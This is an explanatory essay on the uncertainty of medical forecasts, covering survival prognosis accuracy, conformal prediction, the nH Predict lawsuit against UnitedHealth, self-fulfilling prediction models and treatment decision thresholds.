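Half of the patients are alive at 12 months, a quarter at 24 and an eighth at 36. About 16% die in the first 3 months, and only 6% die within a month of the 12-month forecast. About 46% die between 6 and 24 months, which is half to double the median, so the forecast is wrong by more than a factor of two for the other 54%.

Twelve months is only one possible single-number forecast. Average survival is 17 months because a few patients live for many years, and more patients die in the first month than in any other.

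The figures depend on assuming a constant death rate. The table compares a constant rate with one that rises in proportion to time and one that halves each time the elapsed time quadruples. Median survival is 12 months in all three cases.

| Patients who | Constant death rate | Rising death rate | Falling death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| die between months 11 and 13 | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| die within 3 months | 16% | 4% | 29% |
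| live past 36 months | 12.5% | 0.2% | 30% |
| die between months 6 and 24 | 46% | 78% | 24% |

In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) expect survival curves to be closer to the rising pattern when the patients are alike, and to fall steeply and then flatten when the group is mixed. In a mixed group the sickest die first, so the death rate falls among those who remain. Their own 102 patients, newly referred to a Sydney cancer centre with many types of incurable cancer, closely followed the constant-rate pattern, with a median survival of 12 months. Even in the rising pattern, only one patient in eight or nine dies within a month of the predicted time.

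Stockler and colleagues also warn that patients often take a single number as a limit, so someone told "6 months" may feel a year later that the doctor was wrong. A forecast length of stay is misread in the same way if an insurer treats it as the day care should end.

### How far doctors' forecasts miss

Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, asked 343 doctors how long 468 patients entering hospice programmes in Chicago would live. The median survival was 24 days. They counted a forecast as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted, and 20% of forecasts met that standard.

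That figure seems damning until it is set against what chance allows. If each patient's death rate were constant, a doctor who knew every patient's true median and gave it as the forecast would do little better:

| Patient lived | Forecasts equal to the true median | Christakis and Lamont |
|---|---|---|
| less than 0.67 times the forecast | 37% | 63% |
| 0.67 to 1.33 times the forecast | 23% | 20% |
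| more than 1.33 times the forecast | 40% | 17% |

The comparison is rough because hospice patients may not die at a constant rate. Still, it suggests that chance explains most of the low accuracy, while the excess of patients who died earlier than predicted reflects the doctors' optimism. Better judgement could correct that optimism without raising accuracy much above 20%.

Christakis and Lamont also report that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. This figure is an average of the ratios of predicted to actual survival, and patients who die within days dominate it. A forecast of 30 days for a patient who dies the next day adds a ratio of 30. In a commentary printed with the study, the psychiatrist Colin Murray Parkes noted that halving every forecast would have improved accuracy marginally, which suggests a typical error much smaller than fivefold.

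Forecasts in more recent studies of palliative care also tended to be too optimistic. Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues (2026), in *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival of patients attending Palliative Radiation Oncology*, analysed 2,776 forecasts that staff of a Canadian cancer centre made between 2010 and 2014. They counted a forecast as correct if it fell within 30 days or 30% of the actual survival. Of the forecasts, 30.7% were correct, 47.1% were too long and 22.2% were too short. Among the doctors, palliative care physicians were correct most often, about 41% of the time. In the Japanese hospital, the median forecast was 45 days and the median survival was 26 days.

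Forecasts are not always too optimistic. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists made forecasts for 200 patients, who lived a median of 7.6 months. A third of the forecasts were accurate, 43.5% were too short and 23% were too long. The oncologists' ratings of their confidence in each forecast had no significant association with accuracy. Nahm, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of oncologists' estimates of expected survival time in advanced cancer*, pooled seven prospective studies to check the claim that oncologists overestimate survival. According to Shiraishi and colleagues, the estimates were reasonably well calibrated for groups but had limited accuracy for individuals.

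In the Sydney study, forecasts were calibrated across the group but imprecise for individual patients. Oncologists estimated how long half of a group of similar patients would live, and exactly half of the patients lived at least that long. Yet only 5% died within a month of the estimated time, and 32% within three months. The oncologists recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients, and Stockler and colleagues suspect that these were the more straightforward cases.

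### Why a correct model still misses

Parkes concluded from the Chicago results that doctors should stop guessing and use tested indices, which turn symptoms and measures of daily functioning into a score. The statisticians Henderson and Keiding (2005) replied in *Individual survival time prediction using statistical models* that this would not help much. They accept that such indices are useful for groups, but argue that human survival is too uncertain for any statistical analysis to give individual patients a useful single-number forecast.

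In a Danish version of the paper from the same year, Henderson and Keiding tested the claim on 272 patients with lung cancer. They used Parkes's definition of a serious error, which is a forecast less than half or more than double the actual survival. Doctors made serious errors in 49% of cases. Henderson and Keiding then fitted a Cox model, which multiplies a shared death rate by a factor for each patient, using age, sex, activity level, loss of appetite, hoarseness and spread of the cancer. It made serious errors in 52% of cases. The best model they could find added the doctor's forecast as a predictor, and it still made serious errors in 47% of cases.

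They also considered an exactly correct model, with no uncertainty in its estimates, and found that the error rate would usually remain around 50%. With the constant death rate, the best single forecast by Parkes's standard is 16 months rather than the median of 12. The range from half to double that forecast is 8 to 32 months. About 63% of patients are still alive at 8 months and 16% at 32 months, so 47% die within the range. Every other forecast captures fewer, so the lowest possible rate of serious error is 53%. More generally, *Accuracy of point predictions in survival analysis* (Henderson, Jones and Stare, 2001) derives the best possible forecasts for the familiar survival models and concludes that poor prediction is inherent in those models at realistic settings.

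Even which of two patients will die first is uncertain. If the high-risk patient's death rate is θ times the low-risk patient's, the odds that the high-risk patient dies first are θ to 1, so the probability that they live longer is 1/(1 + θ). Henderson and Keiding compared a patient near the top of the risk range with one near the bottom, whose death rates differed by a factor of 4.2. The high-risk patient would outlive the low-risk patient 19% of the time.

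This argument is limited because a model is "exactly right" only for the predictors it uses. A new blood test or scan might divide patients into groups whose members die at more similar times. The rising death rate in the table, for which 78% of patients die between half and double the median, shows how much this could improve forecasts. Ordinary clinical predictors did not achieve this in Henderson and Keiding's experience. In several other data sets, their models made serious errors in 50% to 60% of cases. Prognostic indices have not clearly outperformed doctors since then either. In the Japanese hospital, the AUC for death within 21 days was 0.742 for the Palliative Prognostic Index and 0.732 for the doctors' forecasts, a difference that chance could easily explain.

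### Curves and ranges in place of a date

The fullest alternative to a single predicted date is a survival curve, which gives the chance of surviving to each point in time. A doctor can read from it the median survival time or the chance that a patient will be alive next summer. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) contrasts these curves with more limited outputs. A risk score only compares patients with one another, and a five-year survival probability covers only one point in time. The Kaplan-Meier curves published in trials cover the whole course of survival, but for a population. The paper compares models that use each patient's characteristics to produce an individual curve. That curve still describes a reference class, the patients who share those characteristics, and its probabilities need testing for calibration like any others.

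Few patients want to read a graph, so clinicians have looked for ways to describe the curve in words. Henderson and Keiding suggest dividing it into three equal parts. The doctor would tell a lung cancer patient at median risk that, of 90 similar patients, 30 die within four months, 30 between four and eleven months, and 30 later, and that nobody knows which group the patient belongs to.

For the same patient, the interval with an 80% chance of containing the time of death runs from 34 days to 22 months. They think ordinary prediction intervals are usually too wide to be of practical use, but that seems too harsh. A family can't use this interval to decide when to book a holiday, but its lower end is a good reason to write a will this month.

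Stockler and colleagues build their ranges from multiples of the median. A doctor estimates the median survival of similar patients and adjusts it for the individual. The middle half of patients are expected to live between half and double that figure, the best-off tenth more than three to four times that figure, and the worst-off tenth less than a sixth of it. With a median of 12 months, the typical range is 6 to 24 months, the best case is more than 3 to 4 years and the worst case is less than 2 months. In the Sydney study, 61% of patients lived between half and double their oncologist's estimate, compared with the 46% expected if the death rate were constant.

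Later work by the same research group uses a quarter of the median for the worst case, half to double the median for the typical range, and three times the median for the best case. Under a constant death rate, 16% of patients would die within a quarter of the median, but this multiple suits trials in which only about 10% have died by then.

*Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested these multiples on 15 trials with 8,025 patients. A multiple counted as accurate if the survival time it predicted was within about a third of the time on the trial's own survival curve. In groups taking targeted drugs, which block a specific mutation, the worst-case multiple was accurate in 4 of 5 groups and the multiple for the lower end of the typical range in 2 of 5. In groups receiving immunotherapy, the worst-case multiple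 was accurate in none of 10 groups and the lower typical multiple in only 3.

The rule fails for immunotherapy because the death rate falls steeply over time. Among patients whose first treatment was a single immunotherapy drug, 73% were alive after one year, 58% after two and 43% after five. The annual death rate fell from 27% in the first year to roughly 10% in years three to five, although fewer trials contributed to the later figures. Median survival was 36.5 months, so the worst case under the rule was about 9 months, but a tenth of patients had died by 4.4 months. For such treatments, Smith-Uffen and colleagues recommend giving the percentage of patients alive at one, two and five years. No group was followed long enough to test the best-case multiple.

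Patients appear to like ranges. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, oncologists gave worst-case, most likely and best-case scenarios to 222 patients, and 91% agreed that the format was helpful. But a range based on an inaccurate median is also inaccurate. The oncologists' median estimate was 12 months and median survival was 9, so a typical range of 6 to 24 months should have been nearer 4.5 to 18.

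Another option is to forecast a broad category. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) found that clinicians chose the right category between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the categories. In *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, 62% of forecasts of "days", "weeks", "months" or "years" were right, but more than half of all the forecasts were "years", which covers almost any long survival. White and colleagues also judged that forecasts given as probabilities tended to be more accurate, based on four studies with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78, but AUCs cannot be compared directly with the percentage of correct categories.

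### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a general method for replacing one answer with a set of answers, or a range of values, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any model, including one whose probabilities are poorly calibrated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common "split" version, which a hospital could apply to readmission as follows:

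1. Set aside *n* patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use to build the model.
2. Give each of them a score that measures how badly the model did. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 10%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
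4. For a new patient, score each possible answer in the same way and keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Step 3 works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the *n* earlier ones, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores. The chance that this score falls at or below the threshold is therefore at least 1 − α.

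Suppose the hospital sets aside 1,000 patients with the same mix of risks as the cohort, the model gives each patient their true risk, and patients return exactly as often as expected. The 720 low-risk patients who stay home score 0.1, and the 140 high-risk patients who stay home score 0.3. The 60 high-risk patients who return score 0.7, and the 80 low-risk patients who return score 0.9. With α at 10%, the threshold is the 901st-lowest score, which is 0.7. The table shows the resulting sets at three error rates.

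| Coverage requested (1 − α) | Threshold | Set for a patient at 10% | Set for a patient at 30% | Sets containing the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | no | no | 86% |
| 90% | 0.7 | no | yes or no | 92% |
| 95% | 0.9 | yes or no | yes or no | 100% |

At 80%, the method reproduces the label that missed every readmission. At 95%, it gives every patient both answers, which is always right but gives the nurses no information. Only the 90% row separates the two groups, and it is less informative than the 10% and 30% risks used to produce it.

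The guarantee concerns an average over patients and over the random choice of the patients set aside in step 1, so it does not ensure 90% coverage for an individual patient. In the 90% row, the set contains the true outcome for all the high-risk patients and for 90% of the low-risk ones, but it includes "yes" for only 60 of the 140 patients who return. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers sometimes mistakenly describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual without assumptions about how the data arise. Some variants guarantee it separately for chosen groups, such as men and women, but they need more data. All of them depend on new patients resembling the earlier ones.

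A prediction set is of little use for a yes-or-no outcome. A single answer can be right 90% of the time for patients with a given risk only if that risk is at most 10% or at least 90%. For everyone in between, the set must include both answers, so a patient at 15% gets the same forecast as a patient at 85%. Sets are more helpful when there are many possible answers. In Hullman and colleagues' example, a doctor examines a photograph of a skin condition, and a short list of diagnoses could bring a rare one to mind. Even then, the set does not show which diagnosis is most likely.

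For survival times, the method would give a range, which would still reflect chance. If the death rate is constant and median survival is 12 months, a range that leaves out the first 10% and the last 10% of deaths runs from 1.8 to 40 months. Step 2 also requires a known outcome for each patient. Patients who are still alive when a study ends have no survival time to score, so the basic method does not apply to them without modification.

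## When have uncertain forecasts been acted on as if they were certain?

nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The American company naviHealth developed it, and several insurers have used it for their Medicare Advantage plans, the private, publicly funded alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, began using naviHealth's services in July 2019 and bought the company in May 2020.

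The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists outputs including an estimated length of stay (a point prediction), expected gains in function, the potential for a return to hospital, and the places where similar patients went after discharge.

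In March 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT described how one insurer used such a prediction, in a story reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The algorithm estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, which is not part of UnitedHealth, stopped paying for her care.

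An estimate of 16.6 days describes a group of similar patients. If it was the correct median for patients like her, half of them would still have needed care when the payments stopped. If the stays they needed followed a bell curve with a mean of 16.6 days and a standard deviation of 8, about a third of the patients would need more than 20 days and about 8% more than 28 days, even though the forecast was right for the group.

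### A target of 1%

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises STAT's later stories, which concerned UnitedHealth. NaviHealth told its case managers to keep rehabilitation stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed the margin to 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. According to STAT's own summary on the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* page, employees risked losing their jobs if they did not keep close to the predicted stays. Journalists drew these findings from internal documents and staff, and no court has tested them.

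One per cent of 16.6 days is four hours. With the bell curve above, only about 2% of patients would need a stay that ended within four hours of the forecast, and about 5% would need one within the earlier 3% margin.

STAT describes the 1% as an overall target, which could mean that the average stay had to be within 1% of the average prediction. That is easier to meet, because long and short stays cancel out. But even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, a case manager with 100 such patients would have only a 16% chance of an average within 1% of the forecast. With 10,000 patients, the chance would be 96%. The target therefore makes sense for a whole company, but whether one employee meets it depends mostly on chance, and they can meet it reliably only by changing when patients leave.

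### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and more patients joined later. One of the two, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Healthcare Dive, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing facility after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice, and that his family paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

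*Minnesota judge* (Hilton, 2025) recounts the allegations of another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, who lost coverage after 10 days although her doctor had prescribed a month of therapy. She could not walk without help, and she lost her appeal. She went home because she could not afford the facility, fell three days later, and three days after that went to the emergency room with a severe brain bleed. Even if accurate, her account does not show that the tool caused the denial or that a longer stay would have prevented the bleed.

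The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, which the company denies. Its lawyers say that care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, can approve care, but that only physicians refuse it, and do so without relying on the tool. The lawyers accept that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, but say that each coordinator sets the schedule by clinical judgement. At each review the coordinator either extends coverage or refers the case to a physician.

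This admission matters even if the rest of the company's account is correct. A review on the predicted day may be useful, because many patients are ready to leave then. But if the forecast influences the date of the review, it can also influence when a physician first considers ending the payments, and a reviewer who knows the predicted day may see a patient who is still there as overdue. As the company points out, Medicare's rules already require periodic reviews, so a review alone does not show improper use.

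On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The judge did not decide how the company had used the tool.

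The two sides then fought over documents. In the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to produce:

- its policies on claims for care after hospital since January 2017, before it began using the tool
- all documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, including its goals and expected benefits
- records of the savings it projected when it bought naviHealth
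- performance and pay records for care coordinators and for medical directors who make recommendations about this care
- records of its internal AI review board

The judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool. The case may therefore show how staff used the forecasts but not how accurate the forecasts were. She also left open whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to decide coverage, which the parties can argue later.

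The court moved the deadline for these documents from March 30 to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. By August the plaintiffs were also opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence based on its filed insurance rates (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to request a class action for all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Humana, another insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool.

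Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* cites federal guidance from February 2024 that allows insurers to use algorithms to help predict a patient's needs but not to base coverage decisions on them alone. An insurer could follow that guidance while its physicians still treat a single predicted number as a fixed date.

### Why "90%" is not the tool's error rate

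The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate. They base this on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that the figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, is sympathetic to the plaintiffs.

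Few patients challenge a denial. The plaintiffs put the share at 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. These figures cover all insurers and all kinds of care, so they are not specific to nH Predict either. The table applies both pairs of figures to 10,000 denials, counting a denial as wrong if an appeal reversed it or would have reversed it.

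| Share appealed | Appeals won | Known wrong denials | Denials never appealed | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 18 | 9,980 | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| 12% | 80% | 960 | 8,800 | 9.6% to 97.6% |

The ranges are so wide because nobody knows how appeals of the other denials would have ended. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case 90% is too high for denials as a whole. But the plaintiffs argue that illness and lack of money stop people from appealing, and if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal, many strong cases may never have been reviewed.

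Even a reliable rate for all denials would not be the tool's error rate, because it would leave out patients whose coverage continued and those who were ready to leave on the predicted day. It would also measure the decision to stop paying, which depends on Medicare's criteria and the reviewer's judgement as well as the forecast. An accurate forecast can lead to many wrong denials if the insurer stops paying at the median.

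Researchers would measure the tool's own error by comparing each patient's predicted stay with the stay that patient needed, and reporting how often and by how much the two differed. They would also have to decide how large a gap counts as an error. If patients became ready to leave at a constant rate, even a perfect model's forecast of the true median would count as an error 77% of the time by the standard that Christakis and Lamont applied to survival forecasts.

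Senate investigators reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is the strongest evidence against the company, and it does not depend on the 90% figure. The tool came with naviHealth's staff, procedures and incentives, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to the forecasts.

### Confident answers to a coin toss

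Clinicians can treat weak information as if it settled the outcome even when no software is involved. Gale, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, gave 400 psychiatrists, nurses and social workers in England a one-page description of a young man with severe mental illness. They told participants that the description was one of 20 similar case reports and that 10 of the 20 patients had killed themselves. Participants had to say whether this patient was one of the 10 and how confident they were. The researchers had invented the patient and left out strong warning signs such as earlier suicide attempts.

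The researchers expected most people to choose "not confident at all", with a 50% chance of being right. Only 14% did. Another 40% thought they had about a 65% chance of being right, 44% about an 80% chance, and 2% a chance of 95% or more. Doctors were more cautious, with 23% choosing "not confident at all" compared with 10% of nurses. Neither length of service nor a photograph of a happy, sad or angry face, shown to some participants, had a significant effect.

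Useful clues in the description could have justified confidence above 50%, but not as much confidence as participants reported, because their answers contradict one another. Of the 183 people who were substantially or extremely confident, meaning they claimed a chance of about 80% or more of being right, 105 said the patient had killed himself and 78 said he had not. At least 78 of them, or 43%, would have been wrong whatever the outcome. Across all 400 participants, the average stated chance of being right was 70%, but at most 58% could have been right.

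The study is weak evidence about real patients, because participants' answers had no consequences and the 50% rate was far higher than the rate of suicide among psychiatric patients. It does show that stating the uncertainty plainly is not always enough, since participants were told the odds and most still gave a higher figure.

### Different forecasts for the same patient

Decisions about life support depend on the forecasts that intensive care doctors give families. In *Results from the national sepsis practice survey* (2009), O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues tested how consistent these forecasts are. They mailed American intensive care doctors descriptions of a man with pneumonia and septic shock, a severe infection with dangerously low blood pressure. The severity-of-illness score was the same in every version, but the man was 50 or 70 years old, of normal weight or obese, and had either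 no other disease or recently diagnosed early lung cancer.

Doctors' median estimate of the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 47%, but the middle 90% of estimates ran from 17% to 78%. Differences between versions of the patient did not explain this spread. For the 50-year-old man with normal weight and no cancer, estimates ran from 10% to 69%, and no version had a range narrower than 51 percentage points. A family who heard one doctor's figure could not know that another doctor might have given a very different one.

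Doctors recommended limiting treatment in 9% of the cases, usually through an order not to attempt resuscitation. The odds of such a recommendation rose by 29% for each 10 percentage points of predicted mortality, after adjustment for the patient's characteristics and the expected disability. At that rate, a doctor who predicted 69% mortality for the 50-year-old man would have about 4.5 times the odds of recommending limits as a doctor who predicted 10%.

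Doctors in the survey had nearly six times the odds of recommending limits on care when the patient had early lung cancer, even when the predicted mortality and disability were the same. They may have been thinking of survival after the patient left hospital, which the survey did not ask about.

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask the doctors how confident they were, so the survey shows disagreement but not overconfidence. They cite an earlier study of life-support decisions in which highly confident staff still disagreed considerably with one another. Only 41% of the doctors responded, and all the cases were hypothetical.

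### When doctors withdraw life support

Doctors face the same decision with patients who remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest or a brain haemorrhage. For a haemorrhage they may use the ICH score, which adds up points for features such as age, bleed size and level of consciousness. Each total corresponds to an observed death rate.

A death rate of 100% in the worst category can be weak evidence that death is certain, because such categories often contain few patients. If the true risk were 75%, all the patients in a category of ten would still die about 6% of the time. Ten deaths among ten patients therefore do not rule out that one in four future patients would survive.

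A second problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that some patients die because doctors withdraw treatment. Suppose 100 patients each have a true 80% risk of death with full treatment. If doctors expect them all to die and withdraw life support, all 100 die. The forecast then looks correct, and a score built on these records would give the next such patient no chance of survival. Nothing in the records shows that 20 of them would have lived with full treatment. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people acted on it.

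It is well established that doctors' forecasts and decisions go together. O'Brien and colleagues cite a group of intensive care studies in which doctors' predictions were strongly associated with later withdrawal of mechanical ventilation, orders not to resuscitate, and death in the unit. They also cite a study in which patients with limits on their care had a higher death rate for at least a year, after adjustment for risk.

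These associations may exist because doctors recognised patients who were going to die anyway, or because limiting care led to deaths that treatment would have prevented. Both probably happened with some patients. Researchers cannot count the preventable deaths directly, since they never observe what would have happened with full treatment. They can estimate the number by comparing the patients with similar ones whose treatment continued, or by asking experts to judge from the records who might have recovered. Both estimates depend on how well the records capture what the doctors saw at the bedside.

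### How a harmful model can look accurate

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that the usual tests of a model already in use can miss such harm. Their example is a hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these were the patients it helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

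The effect on the AUC can be calculated for an invented group of 200 patients. Of the 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
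| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients have died by six months, yet the AUC rises because the policy has made the two groups more different. The same happens with life support. Suppose 20% of patients with a good forecast and 80% of those with a bad one would die with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from the patients with a bad forecast, all of them die and the AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.92.

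Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after a hospital starts to act on it. They show that this always happens if the treatment helps every group and the hospital gives it only to patients with a good forecast. If everyone got the treatment before, the group with the bad forecast loses it and does worse. If nobody did, the group with the good forecast gains it and does better. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, but only the first policy is harmful. To tell which has happened, a hospital must know how it treated patients before:

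| Treatment goes to patients with | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| a good forecast | treat everyone | harm | benefit |
| a good forecast | treat no one | benefit | harm |
| a high risk | treat everyone | benefit | harm |
| a high risk | treat no one | harm | benefit |

The last row shows the opposite mistake, in which a hospital abandons a model because acting on its predictions lowered its AUC. Suppose nurses phone the 200 high-risk patients in the invented cohort and halve their risk of readmission from 30% to 15%. This prevents 30 readmissions but lowers the AUC from 0.63 to 0.54, so anyone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had stopped working.

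A model with a high AUC on past patients can still lead to harm, because the proof does not depend on the historical AUC. The harm does not require unusual treatment effects either. In simulations with moderate effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

### Why unchanged calibration means unchanged outcomes

Calibration changes in both examples. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which was correct while such patients got radiotherapy, but only 20% survived once they no longer got it. The readmission model predicted that 30% of the patients the nurses phoned would return, and 15% did. A hospital that checked calibration would see a gap in both cases, but could not tell from the gap alone whether the model had done harm or good. It would have to look at the direction of the gap and how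 treatment had changed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove what follows if no gap appears. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy treats the two groups differently, so the model must give them different predictions. A calibrated model is then right about the frequency of the outcome in each group.
2. If the model was calibrated before the hospital used it, each group's prediction equals its frequency under the earlier policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction equals the frequency under the new policy.
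3. The frequency in each group is therefore the same under both policies. Either the group's treatment did not change, or the change had no effect on the outcome.

They conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. That is correct for the outcome the model predicts, but not in general. If a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival it does not affect, survival stays the same and the model stays calibrated, but those patients avoid the side effects, which was the hospital's reason for building a model.

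### What the proofs assume

The proofs cover a simple case in which patients differ in one feature with two values, and treatment and outcome are each yes or no. Under the earlier policy, the hospital treated all patients or none. The new policy always follows the model's threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same.

Few hospitals meet all of these conditions. Before a model is introduced, doctors usually treat some patients and not others, partly for unrecorded reasons, and afterwards they override the model for some patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases, and features with more than two values, to later work. The table above therefore shows what a changed AUC could mean, but a hospital cannot apply it directly as a test. The warning still holds despite the simplifications, because one example is enough to show that a rising AUC does not prove that patients are better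 off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps in a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction gives weaker evidence because other things change over the same period. They also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome both with and without the treatment.

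The proofs are about probabilities, and point predictions can behave differently. If an insurer stopped paying on the day a tool predicted and patients then left, recorded stays would match the predictions more closely and the tool would look more accurate. If the tool had instead given patients a 50% chance of staying longer than 17 days, and the insurer stopped paying on day 17, far fewer than half would stay longer and the tool would look worse. Nobody outside UnitedHealth can check whether anything like this happened with nH Predict without the tool's data, which the court did not require the company to produce.

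### Which harms come from the missing uncertainty

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have changed if each forecast had come with its full range. For nH Predict, the range might have changed little, because an insurer that saves money when patients leave early can stop paying at the lower end of a range as easily as at the median. The plaintiffs allege that the motive was cost and that the tool's creator designed it to save insurers money. But a single number also gives managers a standard for judging staff. A manager can demand stays within 1% of 16.6 days, but could not sensibly do so if the forecast were "9 to 25 days for two thirds of patients". A range would also help a family or doctor who appeals to argue that a long stay is normal.

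Leaving out the uncertainty matters more directly in decisions about life support. It harms patients whose families would have continued treatment if they had known that a forecast of certain death was based on a handful of patients, or that another doctor would have given a much lower figure. Some families would stop treatment even at a predicted mortality of 80%, because the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability, and they would not be wrong to do so.

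The radiotherapy model caused harm because it predicted who would live longest under the earlier policy, while the hospital needed to know who would benefit from radiotherapy. Even an exact risk for each group, calibrated on millions of past patients, would not have prevented this, so an uncertainty interval would not have helped. Other models, such as miscalibrated alerts and risk equations, do harm because their percentages are wrong for the patients they are used on, and these can be fixed by correcting the model.

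## How is a probability turned into a treatment decision?

A 30% risk may justify a phone call but not an operation. To decide whether to treat, a doctor needs to know how much the treatment would help a patient who is going to have the predicted event, and how much it would harm one who isn't.

### Deriving the decision threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who would have the event (or already has the disease), and H the harm of treating one who would not. Both must be in the same units, such as the chance of death or severe illness. If the patient's risk is *p*, treatment brings B with probability *p* and H with probability 1 − *p*. On average, treating is better when

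*p* × B > (1 − *p*) × H

which rearranges to

*p* > H / (H + B)

The rule is to treat when the predicted risk is above a decision threshold, *t*. The odds at the threshold, *t* / (1 − *t*), equal H / B, where H is the harm of treating someone needlessly and B is the benefit of treating someone who needs it. A threshold of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers missing a case nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly. The rule uses only the predicted risk, and statisticians disagree about whether an interval around that risk should also affect the decision.

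Pauker and Kassirer first described this threshold in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended it to cases where the doctor can order a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test and acts on the result in between.

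Prostate biopsy is a common example. Doctors generally advise a biopsy for men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker, but only a small proportion of these men have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one such cancer, and who is therefore using a threshold of 10%.

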